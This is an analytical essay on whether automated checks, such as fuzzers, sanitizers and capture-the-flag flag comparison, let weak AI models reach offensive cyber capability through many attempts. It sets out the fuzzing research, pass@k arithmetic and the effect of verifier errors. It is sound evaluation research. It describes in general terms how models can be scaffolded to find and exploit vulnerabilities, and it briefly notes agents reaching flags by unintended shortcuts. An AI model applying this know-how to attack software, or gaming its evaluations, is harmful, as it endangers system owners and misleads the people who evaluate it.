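# Automated verifiers and the cyber capability of weak AI models

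## The claim and the terms it needs

A verifier is a program that automatically decides whether a candidate answer or attempt has succeeded. With a good verifier, a source of answers can be less reliable and still be useful. Suppose a program proposes solutions to equations and is right one time in fifty. A single proposal is probably wrong, and a user who receives fifty has about one correct answer but can't tell which it is. A second program can check each proposal in a fraction of a second by substituting it into the equation and comparing the two sides. The user can then run both programs all night and see only the proposals that pass, even though the first program is no better at solving equations than before.

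In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) likewise argues that an unreliable answer from generative AI is tolerable when checking it is far easier than producing it. But even in the toy case, a verifier can only pick out a right answer that the guesser has produced, so a guesser that is never right stays useless however long it runs. And if the verifier passes wrong answers, the user has to work out which of the accepted answers are right.

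Many tasks in computer security allow an automatic check of whether an attempt has worked. An AI model that is usually wrong about how to break a piece of software may therefore succeed if it can try many times and keep what works, a procedure called generate-and-verify. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that security suits this procedure unusually well. An intruder normally knows at once whether an attempt has worked, because restricted data has come out or access has opened up, and the money at stake can pay for many attempts. If they are right, safety tests that give a model only a few unaided tries will understate what a determined person could do with it. Weaker models might then deserve some of the attention that governments and developers give to the most powerful ones.

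### Models and the systems around them

An AI model is a program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that takes an input and returns an output. A language model takes text and returns text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a program or remember earlier attempts. Engineers add those abilities with a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software around the model that provides its tools, memory, instructions, retries and checks. An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it take many steps towards a goal with little human help. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as the agent's fixed code, which includes everything in the agent that the model does not produce.

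"System" is a looser term. Two broad surveys of the field, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev), use it for one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. A study of verifiers needs a wider definition that covers the model, its scaffold, its verifier and its computing budget. The budget is included because a model with ten tries and the same model with ten thousand are, in practice, different tools. The verifier is named separately, although *SIA* lists it as just another component of the agent, because the dispute is about what the verifier contributes.

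These distinctions determine who or what gets credit for a test result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test protocol together, and that evaluators can mistakenly credit the model with skill that comes from the software around it. If an expert has written into the scaffold a list of the places where flaws are usually found, a good score reflects the list as well as the model, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

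A frontier model is one of the strongest available at the time of a study, and a small model is a cheap, much weaker one. Both labels go out of date quickly, so a comparison means little without the models' names and their size or price. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Such models range from small to very large. Openness matters here because whoever holds the weights can put any scaffold around them and run as many attempts as the hardware allows. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and people can use it where no provider is monitoring them.

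### Vulnerabilities, exploits and flags

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen official definitions, several of which also cover an organisation's procedures and internal controls. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines the term more narrowly, as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Such a flaw lets someone read, alter or block what they should not.

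The CVE Program maintains the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each catalogued flaw has its own identifier, called a CVE (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same flaw. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, partner organisations around the world assign the identifiers and publish the records. The catalogue covers only disclosed flaws, so a vulnerability has no CVE if nobody has found it or if whoever found it has kept it secret.

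An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's code on someone else's machine.

Many tests of AI systems borrow a format from security competitions called capture the flag. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, where only someone who solves the puzzle should be able to read it. In the version that Wei and colleagues describe, the agent receives a task description and some starter files and submits the flag as its solution. The verifier only has to compare two strings, which is about as clean a check as security testing offers. But it doesn't check how the agent got the flag, so an agent that finds it through an unintended shortcut scores the same as one that solves the puzzle. Difficulty also varies enormously, with some task sets drawn from a contest for high-school students and others from professional-level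 competitions, so readers learn little about a model's ability from the bare statement that it "solves capture-the-flag tasks".

### Four stages of an attack and how to check each

An attack involves several kinds of work, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, warns against confusing vulnerability discovery with exploit development, since an attacker needs both. Confirming that a suspected flaw is real and operating inside a network after the first break-in are also worth treating as separate stages. The quality of the available check varies a good deal between stages.

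Claims to have found a flaw are the hardest to verify. When a model reads source code and reports a flaw, the report itself doesn't show whether the flaw is real. If researchers already know of the flaw, because they planted it or it has a CVE record, they can compare the report with a description of it, though someone still has to judge whether the two descriptions refer to the same mistake. For software with unknown flaws, no such description exists. A search that finds nothing also proves very little, since the code may be sound or the search may have been poor.

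Confirmation turns a written description of a suspected flaw into something a machine can observe, typically an input that makes the program crash. Sanitizers, tools that engineers build into a test version of a program, also make hidden memory errors visible. A crash alone can mislead, because it may come from a different flaw. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities that Epoch AI describes, therefore runs each input on both the vulnerable version of the program and the version the developers repaired. The model receives a description of the flaw and must produce an input that crashes only the vulnerable version. This method works well for errors that cause crashes. It doesn't help when a web shop shows one customer another customer's invoices, because somebody must first specify what the program should have done.

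An exploit is often easy to test, because an observer can check whether it did what it was built to do. ExploitGym, another benchmark in Epoch AI's review, places a secret string where a model can reach it only by running code of its own choosing on the target, so retrieving the string shows that the model got in. A second language model judges whether it got in through the intended vulnerability, so only part of the check is mechanical. ExploitBench instead grades partial progress on a scale of 16 capabilities, from limited control of the program up to full code execution. A working exploit also shows that the suspected flaw was real, so a model that is good at building exploits can use them to check its own list of suspected flaws.

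Operating inside a network means chaining steps across several machines, for example using access to a web server to reach a database behind it. Researchers test this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for the purpose. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) treats this stage as a test of whether an agent can link its steps across machines rather than exploit one isolated flaw. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, scores its own ranges by the number of steps an agent completes. This check is workable because the institute laid out the steps itself. Checks that rely on a looser judgement of whether an action succeeded have been error-prone. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of agents moving from machine to machine, reports that its judge sometimes rejected real successes and sometimes accepted actions on insufficient evidence.

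Network operations bring a second difficulty, separate from recognising success, because the attacker may be unable to start afresh after a failed attempt. Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset or copy from settings that retain the effects of every attempt. A program on the attacker's own computer is resettable, so a failed attempt uses some time and electricity but doesn't affect the next one. A live login page may lock the account after several failures, and a live network may log the intrusion and alert its owners. In these settings the attacker may get only one try, and even a perfect verifier is of little use if it detects the failure afterwards.

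Wei and colleagues write that security tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". This is close to true of the capture-the-flag tasks in their experiments, and roughly true of building exploits on a private copy of the target. But it is a poor description of finding vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code or working inside someone else's network.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that verifiers make weak models dangerous may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

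The most modest claim is the improvement claim, that adding a verifier raises any model's success rate. Testing it requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without the verifier, and with the same budget, since extra attempts alone might help a little. The equation-guesser example suggests that the claim could fail on tasks the model never gets right and on tasks where the check is bad.

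The parity claim, which is stronger, holds that a verifier lets a small model match a more capable one. Whether this is true depends on the tools and number of attempts the more capable model is allowed. A small model with a verifier and a thousand attempts might equal a frontier model that answers once, unaided, and still fall far behind the same frontier model with the same verifier. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first matters to an attacker who has no access to the frontier model, and the second to someone who wants to know whether model quality still matters. The models can also be compared at equal numbers of attempts or at equal spending, and these can favour opposite sides when one model is much cheaper than the other.

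The most consequential claim is the threshold claim, that a verifier can raise a small model to a level that safety policies classify as dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards. For example, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers use "high" cyber risk to mean automating whole operations from end to end, or discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Parity with a stronger model does not determine whether a small model has crossed a threshold, because the stronger model may itself be below it, or so far above it that the small model can cross it while still trailing badly.

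### What each kind of evidence can show

Software testing has the longest record of using automatic checks to search for flaws, starting well before language models existed. That record shows which failures a machine can recognise easily and which it misses. Most of it involves no language model, so it cannot show what one adds.

If we know each attempt's chance of success and the check's error rate, we can calculate exactly how success grows with the number of attempts. We have to measure whether a real model's attempts behave as the formulas assume.

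Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the system around it bear most directly on the improvement claim. Their weakness, which Riegler and colleagues identify, is that a new scaffold often adds a verifier, better tools and considerable human expertise at once. Unless the experimenters remove these parts one at a time, they can attribute the gain only to the combination.

Benchmarks are the natural evidence on parity because they put many models through the same tasks with the same check. But they reveal little about what the verifier itself contributes, since no model is tested without it. An agent is using generate-and-verify only if it can consult the check while it works, not if evaluators merely apply the check at the end to compute a score. Published scores do not always make clear which was the case. They also count attempts differently. In Epoch AI's compilation, the UK AI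 Security Institute reports average success on single attempts at capture-the-flag tasks, while OpenAI credits a model with a task if any of twelve attempts succeeds (pass@12). The *2026 Singapore Consensus* calls on evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the success criteria and the elicitation procedure, meaning the effort they made to draw out the model's best performance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that results on tests before release do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

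Reports from searches of real software avoid that last problem because nobody planted the flaws, but they make it hard to tell what caused a result. When a company finds many more vulnerabilities after adopting a new model, the model may be better, or the company may have spent more on looking. Epoch AI raises this concern about the searches with Mythos Preview. Companies also choose what to publish, and a success rate can't be calculated from a list of successes without the number of attempts.

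Policy documents are another kind of evidence. Several developers publish safety frameworks in which they commit to particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated threshold. The threshold claim depends on these documents because they define "dangerous" and show whether the developer tests a bare model or a model with tools, retries and a budget. They cannot show that a given system has reached the threshold, or that the developer set it in the right place.

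## What software testing shows about cheap, automatic checks

Fuzzing is the clearest example of pairing poor guesses with an automatic check. A program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to the software under test and checks whether the software fails. The simplest fuzzers contain no information about the software they test, so any real flaws they find are due to the number of attempts and the check.

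### Random characters and UNIX programs

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Rain on the line put stray characters into the commands, which crashed basic programs that should at worst have printed an error message. Miller made the problem a graduate class assignment in autumn 1988, according to the project's page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

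For the published study, the three wrote a program that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters. They fed these to 88 standard UNIX programs, including text editors, compilers and the mail program, on seven versions of the operating system. After each run, a script checked for a core file, the snapshot of memory that UNIX saves when a program crashes. The researchers also counted programs that hung, running indefinitely without doing anything useful. On the six versions tested at any length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial product testing, had the lowest rate, but 12 of the 49 programs tested on it still failed.

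The automatic testing produced a list of inputs that caused failures. People then read the source code to find out why, and most often they found mistakes in handling arrays and pointers, the parts of a program that keep track of where data sits in memory. One bug exposed by the random input came from the same programming practice that the Internet worm of 1988 had exploited as one of its ways into other computers. Miller and colleagues did not try to show that anyone could exploit the crashes they found, and they wrote that they could not estimate how many bugs remained. When Miller repeated the work with other colleagues in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), the systems had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates.

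### The oracle problem

This experiment did not test whether a program's output was right. A program that printed nonsense and then stopped normally counted as a success. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program behaved correctly, and for most software a good one is hard to find. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys attempts to automate this decision and sorts them by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from.

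A specified oracle relies on a formal statement of what the program should do. For a program that squares numbers, the statement is that the output equals the input times itself, and a machine can check any output against it. Few real programs have such a statement, and the statements that do exist tend to become outdated as the software changes.

Where there is no specification, testers may be able to derive an oracle from something else, such as an older version of the program or a second version that another team wrote independently. They can also use a relation that must hold between the outputs of several runs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the value of e to the power 0.3 still knows that multiplying it by e to the power −0.3 must give 1. If the program's two answers don't multiply to 1, at least one is wrong. Both answers can still be wrong when the check passes, as they would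 be if the program always returned 1.

An implicit oracle uses knowledge that applies to nearly all programs. A calculator that crashes when the user presses a key has failed, whatever the key was for. The tester can see this without a specification or any understanding of arithmetic.

When none of these is available, a person has to judge, for example by reading a route from a map program and deciding if it is sensible. Barr and colleagues focus mainly on reducing the work of this human oracle. They point out that people take longer to judge the results of arbitrary, machine-generated inputs than of realistic ones, so random generators are particularly ill-suited to tests that a person has to judge.

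A crash is an implicit oracle that suits fuzzing because the rule "do not crash" applies to every possible input, while most other rules connect particular inputs with particular outputs. A fuzzer that sends random text to a tax calculator cannot work out the tax due, but it can detect that the calculator has crashed.

In the survey's terms, an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. A crash check is close to complete, because programs that work properly seldom crash. It is far from sound, because it accepts any wrong answer produced without a crash. A crash is therefore usually worth investigating, but the absence of crashes is only weak evidence that a program has no flaws. Even a crash is not always a flaw, since crashing may be acceptable or intended in some systems. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching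 of Software Testing*, regards oracles in general as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

### Making hidden errors visible

A plain crash check misses many bugs, even among memory errors. Miller and colleagues noticed that the same mistake could crash a program on one make of computer and have no visible effect on another. A program that writes to the wrong place in memory may fail later and somewhere else, or not fail at all during the test.

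Sanitizers address this weakness. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes the one Google built for C and C++, languages that leave memory management largely to the programmer. When engineers build a test version of a program, the tool adds a small check to the program's memory reads and writes. It also keeps a map of which memory the program may currently use. It puts a forbidden margin around each block of data and keeps memory off limits for a while after the program gives it back. If the program touches a forbidden area, the added code stops it immediately and reports where the error happened. This turns a silent mistake into a crash, which the fuzzer can already detect.

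AddressSanitizer slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 73% on average and raised memory use about 3.4 times. LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of two times. That is a small slowdown for this kind of tool. According to Serebryany and colleagues, two established alternatives slowed the same benchmarks by 10 and 20 times, although they detect a somewhat different set of errors. The overhead matters because it limits how many attempts a machine can check in a day.

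In its first ten months of use on Chromium, the open-source browser, AddressSanitizer detected over 300 previously unknown bugs in the browser's own code and the libraries it relies on. The reports came mainly from fuzzing and from Chromium's existing unit tests, which are small, routine tests written by developers. The unit test results are relevant to the improvement claim, that a verifier raises any model's success rate, because a better check exposed new errors without better inputs. Serebryany and colleagues do not say how many of the bugs came from each source, so the size of this effect is unknown.

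They also state that the tool has no false positives, after they fixed several kinds of spurious report during development. A report therefore means that a real memory error has occurred, though not necessarily one that endangers anyone. The tool still misses some errors, for instance when a stray access lands in another block that the program is allowed to use. Reliable reports and modest overhead make a sanitizer attractive as a verifier for AI systems, and Anthropic has used one in its own searches of real software.

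### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

Since 1989, many fuzzers have begun to use feedback from the program they test. They record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach somewhere new, and modify those to make the next batch. Böhme and Cadar (2020) write in *Fuzzing* that this feedback lets a fuzzer get gradually deeper into a program. It amounts to a second automatic check, which detects partial progress long before anything crashes.

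When checks are automatic and each attempt takes little computing time, one way to look for more flaws is to add computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in a separate paper also titled *Fuzzing*, measured how much this helps. They ran two widely used fuzzers of the newer kind, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Most runs lasted six hours, and the longest lasted three months. One group of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities, so the researchers could record when the fuzzer found each one.

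Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same flaws. On the programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in five hours and forty minutes. Finding additional flaws in the same time was harder, because each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same small number of new vulnerabilities. A steady supply of discoveries therefore required exponential growth in computing. A straight line fitted to new vulnerabilities against doublings explained more than 97% of the variation.

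In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, a company fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then uses a hundred times as many machines, 2.5 million, for a month and finds five critical bugs. After the company fixes them, an attacker running the same fuzzer on a hundred times more machines again, 250 million, would find at most five more critical bugs in a month.

The reason is that some flaws are far easier to hit than others. Suppose that a random input has probability pᵢ of triggering flaw i. After n inputs, the expected number of different flaws found is

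S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all the flaws and each term is the chance that at least one of the n inputs has triggered that flaw. Now imagine a program with ten flaws, of which random inputs trigger the commonest once in 1,000 tries, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000 and so on. The tenth comes up once in 512,000 tries. Doubling the number of inputs brings roughly one more flaw within reach, and most of the extra inputs only trigger flaws that the tester already has. In simulations where the probabilities were spread out in this way, Böhme and Falk obtained curves much like those from the real fuzzers.

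The result would not hold if all flaws were equally hard to find, or if only one remained. For the main results, the researchers rescaled the timings of their recorded runs instead of running hundreds of machines. They also assumed that every machine would instantly share what it found, which makes their cost estimates optimistic. The formula describes a fuzzer without feedback, so for newer fuzzers, which use feedback, the law is supported by the measurements and not by the formula. These measurements were not perfectly regular, and on one program, libxml2, progress jumped unexpectedly before settling into a new straight line.

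Most importantly, the law describes a single fuzzer given more and more computing. A better fuzzer changes the chance that each input leads to a discovery. Practitioners who commented on the findings made this point, and one noted that a fuzzer given the grammar of a program's input can cover more code with a fraction of the computing. Böhme and Falk agree that progress lies in smarter fuzzers, because even a small rise in the chance of discovery per input makes a large difference over a long search.

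### Fuzzing at scale

The largest public example is Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service launched in 2016 that continuously fuzzes important open-source software and reports failures to the developers. Five months after launch, it covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service covered 1,311 projects by September 2025 and has helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. Some benchmarks of AI models also draw on its archive.

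The yield per run is low. Shirai and colleagues analysed 61,444 bugs and almost a million builds (compiled versions of a project), and found that the median project produced about one bug report for every fifty builds. Earlier studies that they summarise found that the rate of discovery fell over time in most projects, as Böhme and Falk's result would suggest. Those studies also found that recent code changes had introduced about 77% of the bugs, so much of what continuous fuzzing catches is new mistakes rather than old ones that earlier searches missed.

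Fuzzing still takes a good deal of human work. Developers have to write fuzz targets, short pieces of code that connect the fuzzer to a particular part of the project, and a poor target can leave most of the software untested. Shirai and colleagues excluded every project with fewer than ten bugs, which removed more than half of the 1,311 projects. Some of the excluded projects had only just joined. For the rest, the researchers thought the low counts were more likely due to a faulty setup or shallow testing than to an absence of bugs.

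### Flaws that never cause a crash

When a web shop shows one customer another customer's invoices, it doesn't crash or access forbidden memory, so even a sanitizer won't detect the flaw. Detecting it takes a specified oracle, and an oracle written for invoices would miss the same mistake with delivery addresses.

Whole classes of vulnerability don't usually cause a crash. One study that Shirai and colleagues cite compared catalogued vulnerabilities across programming languages. In C files, the most common type was an error in the bounds of a memory buffer, which sanitizers are good at catching. In PHP, a language widely used for websites, it was cross-site scripting, in which a site passes one person's code to another visitor's browser. This doesn't usually crash the website, so we can't infer much about websites from evidence that crash checks find many flaws in C programs.

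Fuzzing can also find errors of logic and arithmetic. Google (2017) gave the example of a calculation in the encryption library OpenSSL that mishandled a carried digit. But a wrong sum doesn't normally crash anything, so a tester needs a further check to catch it, such as a second calculation to compare with the first, which is a derived oracle. Another study summarized by Shirai and colleagues tested 13 fuzzers on more than 100 vulnerabilities that researchers had planted in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers were best at finding memory corruption and mistakes in managing resources, and worse at finding numerical errors.

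Crash checks also don't show whether a failure matters for security. Some crashes only stop a program that the user can restart, while others point to an error that an attacker could use to take control. In an earlier analysis of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs, 52% mainly harmed availability, for example by crashing the program or exhausting its memory. Such bugs can be serious for a server that must stay online but trivial for a program on someone's laptop. Google also noted that not every project counts slow responses and excessive memory use as bugs. The share of bugs that are security flaws varies by programming language. Fuzzing often finds bugs in projects written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, but fewer than 10% of those bugs are vulnerabilities. The number of crashes that a fuzzer or language model produces is therefore a poor measure of danger.

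### From random guesses to informed ones

Fuzzing shows that a generator with almost no information about the software it tests can still find real vulnerabilities, provided that the check is automatic and each attempt takes very little time and compute. This supports the claim about weak models, since it would be hard to argue that a small language model is too unreliable in principle to do the same. However, a fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, so this evidence covers only finding and confirming flaws.

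A language model that replaces a fuzzer produces candidates far more slowly and at a much higher price. Most of the programs that Böhme and Falk tested ran more than 1,000 times per second on one machine, or about 86 million times a day. If one attempt by a language model costs as much as a million random inputs, it must be a million times more likely to succeed to give the same value for money.

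This is easily possible for some flaws. Barr and colleagues note that nonsense strings are good at exploring shallow parts of a program but rarely get past its internal comparisons. Suppose a program continues only if its input begins with a particular eight-letter word. Random lower-case letters will match the word about once in 209 billion tries, whereas a model given the documentation can write it on the first attempt. The model therefore has a vastly higher pᵢ for every flaw behind that comparison. It may not help with flaws that depend on a strange input nobody would think of, where a fuzzer's random inputs have an advantage.

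Google has combined the two approaches. In 2023 it began using language models to write fuzz targets, leaving the fuzzer to generate the inputs. The Hacker News (2024) reported that one of these targets led to the discovery of a vulnerability in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have uncovered it. It also said such a bug could last so long in heavily tested software because running a line of code during a test doesn't guarantee that the function containing it is free of bugs. In this case the model wrote a better fuzz target, and the automatic check was of a kind that testers had used for years.

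Böhme and Falk's result suggests that improving the generator helps more than running it longer, which favours the stronger model wherever both have the same check. Yet a small model that can read code may be a far better generator than a random one, and it can direct a search towards places that fuzzers have not reached. If its chances of finding a flaw vary as widely from one flaw to another as a fuzzer's do, it will also keep finding the easy ones again and need many more attempts to find each new one. It may do even worse than the formula predicts, because the formula treats every input as an independent draw, while a model that misinterprets a piece of code may repeat the mistake on the next hundred attempts.

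## The arithmetic of many attempts and one check

Suppose a model solves a particular task on 2% of its attempts. It fails on the other 98%, and if the attempts are independent, two failures in a row have probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. A hundred failures in a row have probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 87%. For a success rate p and k attempts, the same reasoning gives

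pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a success rate of 0.2% needs about 1,000 attempts to do as well. When success is rare, a model that is ten times less reliable needs roughly ten times as many attempts. This does not hold at p = 0, where the formula gives zero for every k.

The formula applies to a real system only if the model has some chance of success, its attempts vary, the verifier can identify a correct answer, and every attempt starts from the same situation. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan sets similar conditions for turning computing power into results. He requires a model that can make sensible decisions as it searches, and a verifier that is fast, accurate and works without human involvement.

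A language model's attempts at a task vary because it chooses its words with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Without randomness, every attempt would be essentially the same, and a hundred would be no more useful than one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 when it had one attempt and 0.8 when it had a hundred. An evaluator who chooses the best settings for a single attempt may therefore underestimate what the model can do with many.

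Repeating the same mistake doesn't violate independence in the sense used here. A model that keeps misreading the same piece of code has a low p on that task, and the formula still holds if the evaluator uses that p rather than a success rate measured on other tasks. The formula does fail for agents that learn from their earlier attempts, because those attempts are not independent. Wei and colleagues tested an agent that revised its own instructions after each failure, so they had to count its successes directly.

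### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of runs. They could make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues, who took the metric from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues, made more runs than they needed and averaged over them. If n runs, with n at least as large as k, include c successes, their estimate for the task is

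1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success.

For example, suppose 2 of 20 runs succeed and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 15,504 possible groups of five runs, 8,568 contain no success, so the estimate is about 45%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula gives only 41%. This shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average because it in effect lets the same run appear more than once in a group, leaving fewer distinct runs that could succeed.

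Chen and colleagues evaluated Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. It solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

The estimator doesn't work for more attempts than the evaluator has made. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI computed its pass@12 scores for o3 and o4-mini from 16 runs, which is too few to estimate pass@1,000 directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of extrapolating from small samples against the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. The usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms, often predicted poorly at high k. The paper's own method, which models how difficulty varies between problems, was more accurate.

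Tasks on which every run failed are the hardest to extrapolate from. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing a hundred attempts in a row, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in a thousand. So an evaluator who sees a hundred failures can't tell whether the model is incapable of the task or would succeed with more attempts.

### Why the average rises slowly

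Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks, and this average rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula suggests. If a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark on 3.9% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%, its average success rate is 2%, as in the first example. After a hundred attempts at each task, it will have solved about 98% of the easier tasks but under 10% of the harder ones. The overall figure is 54%, lower than the 87% the formula gives for a uniform 2% rate, because most of the extra attempts at the easier tasks come after the model has already solved them.

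*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, changed as models made up to 10,000 independent attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. This was a more than 300-fold increase, but if every problem had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts would have given about 86%. The eight models of the Pythia family, which may have seen less code in training, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts. Their true success rates may not be exactly zero, but they were too low for 10,000 attempts to help.

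A stronger model shows the same effect with far fewer attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. At the measured success rates, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

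On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with data on mathematics problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They also showed that if enough problems have success rates close to zero, the share of problems left unsolved eventually falls only as a power of the number of attempts, k⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.3, for instance, halving the number of unsolved problems takes ten times as many attempts. Böhme and Falk's result for fuzzers arises in a similar way, because their formula for the expected number of different flaws found is the sum of pass@k over all the flaws.

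An average success rate can understate or overstate the danger to real software. It understates the risk from an attacker who would accept any one of many targets, because that attacker can succeed on the easiest. If an attacker needs to get into one well-defended system, only the success rate on that system matters, and it may be close to zero.

Brown and colleagues also provide evidence on parity, the claim that a verifier lets a small model match a more capable one. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. With the same scaffold, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the cost. The stronger models had only one attempt in these comparisons.

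They also compared a smaller and a larger Llama 3 model using equal amounts of computation. The smaller model had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, while the larger one almost always had higher coverage on competitive programming. Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes, but the weaker models' curves were shifted towards more attempts. This suggests that on a given type of task, a weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. If the stronger model gets more attempts too, it stays ahead until both have solved nearly everything they can.

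### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far the calculation has assumed that the verifier always recognises a right answer and never accepts a wrong one. Real verifiers make both kinds of error. Let p again be the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Among N candidates, the verifier accepts Npt right ones and N(1 − p)f wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

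pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are valid, and accepts all the valid ones. If it also accepts 5% of the invalid ones, 495 invalid candidates get through and only about 17% of what it accepts is valid. If it accepts 0.1% of them, about ten get through and about 91% of what it accepts is valid. A person reviewing the accepted candidates by hand would read about six for every valid one in the first case and about 1.1 in the second.

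The table gives the share of accepted candidates that are right for several success rates, again for a verifier that accepts every valid candidate.

| Candidates that are right | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong ones | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A verifier with a low false-acceptance rate can still accept mostly wrong candidates if right ones are even rarer. As a rough guide, half the accepted candidates are wrong when the false-acceptance rate equals the model's success rate. Weak models have low success rates, so they need better verifiers than strong models do. More attempts produce more accepted candidates but not a higher share of right ones, because the number of attempts, N, cancels out of the formula.

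False rejections do much less harm if the system can try again. If a verifier rejects a fifth of right answers, the effective success rate falls from 2% to 1.6%, and the chance of getting an accepted right answer in a hundred attempts falls from 87% to 80%. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found a similar contrast in mathematics, code and formal-proof tasks. The paper measured how many more problems a model solved when it used information from earlier runs to divide its attempts between problems. This gain persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

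False rejections matter a great deal when a model makes only one attempt, because there is no other attempt to replace a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Iyengar gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs, with a language model judging the fixes. With one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes through the judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes. The improvement claim, that adding a verifier raises any model's success rate, is therefore false when the verifier is imperfect and the model makes a single attempt.

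Even mechanical checks are sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code, so some wrong fixes could pass by chance. In the programming contest data, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

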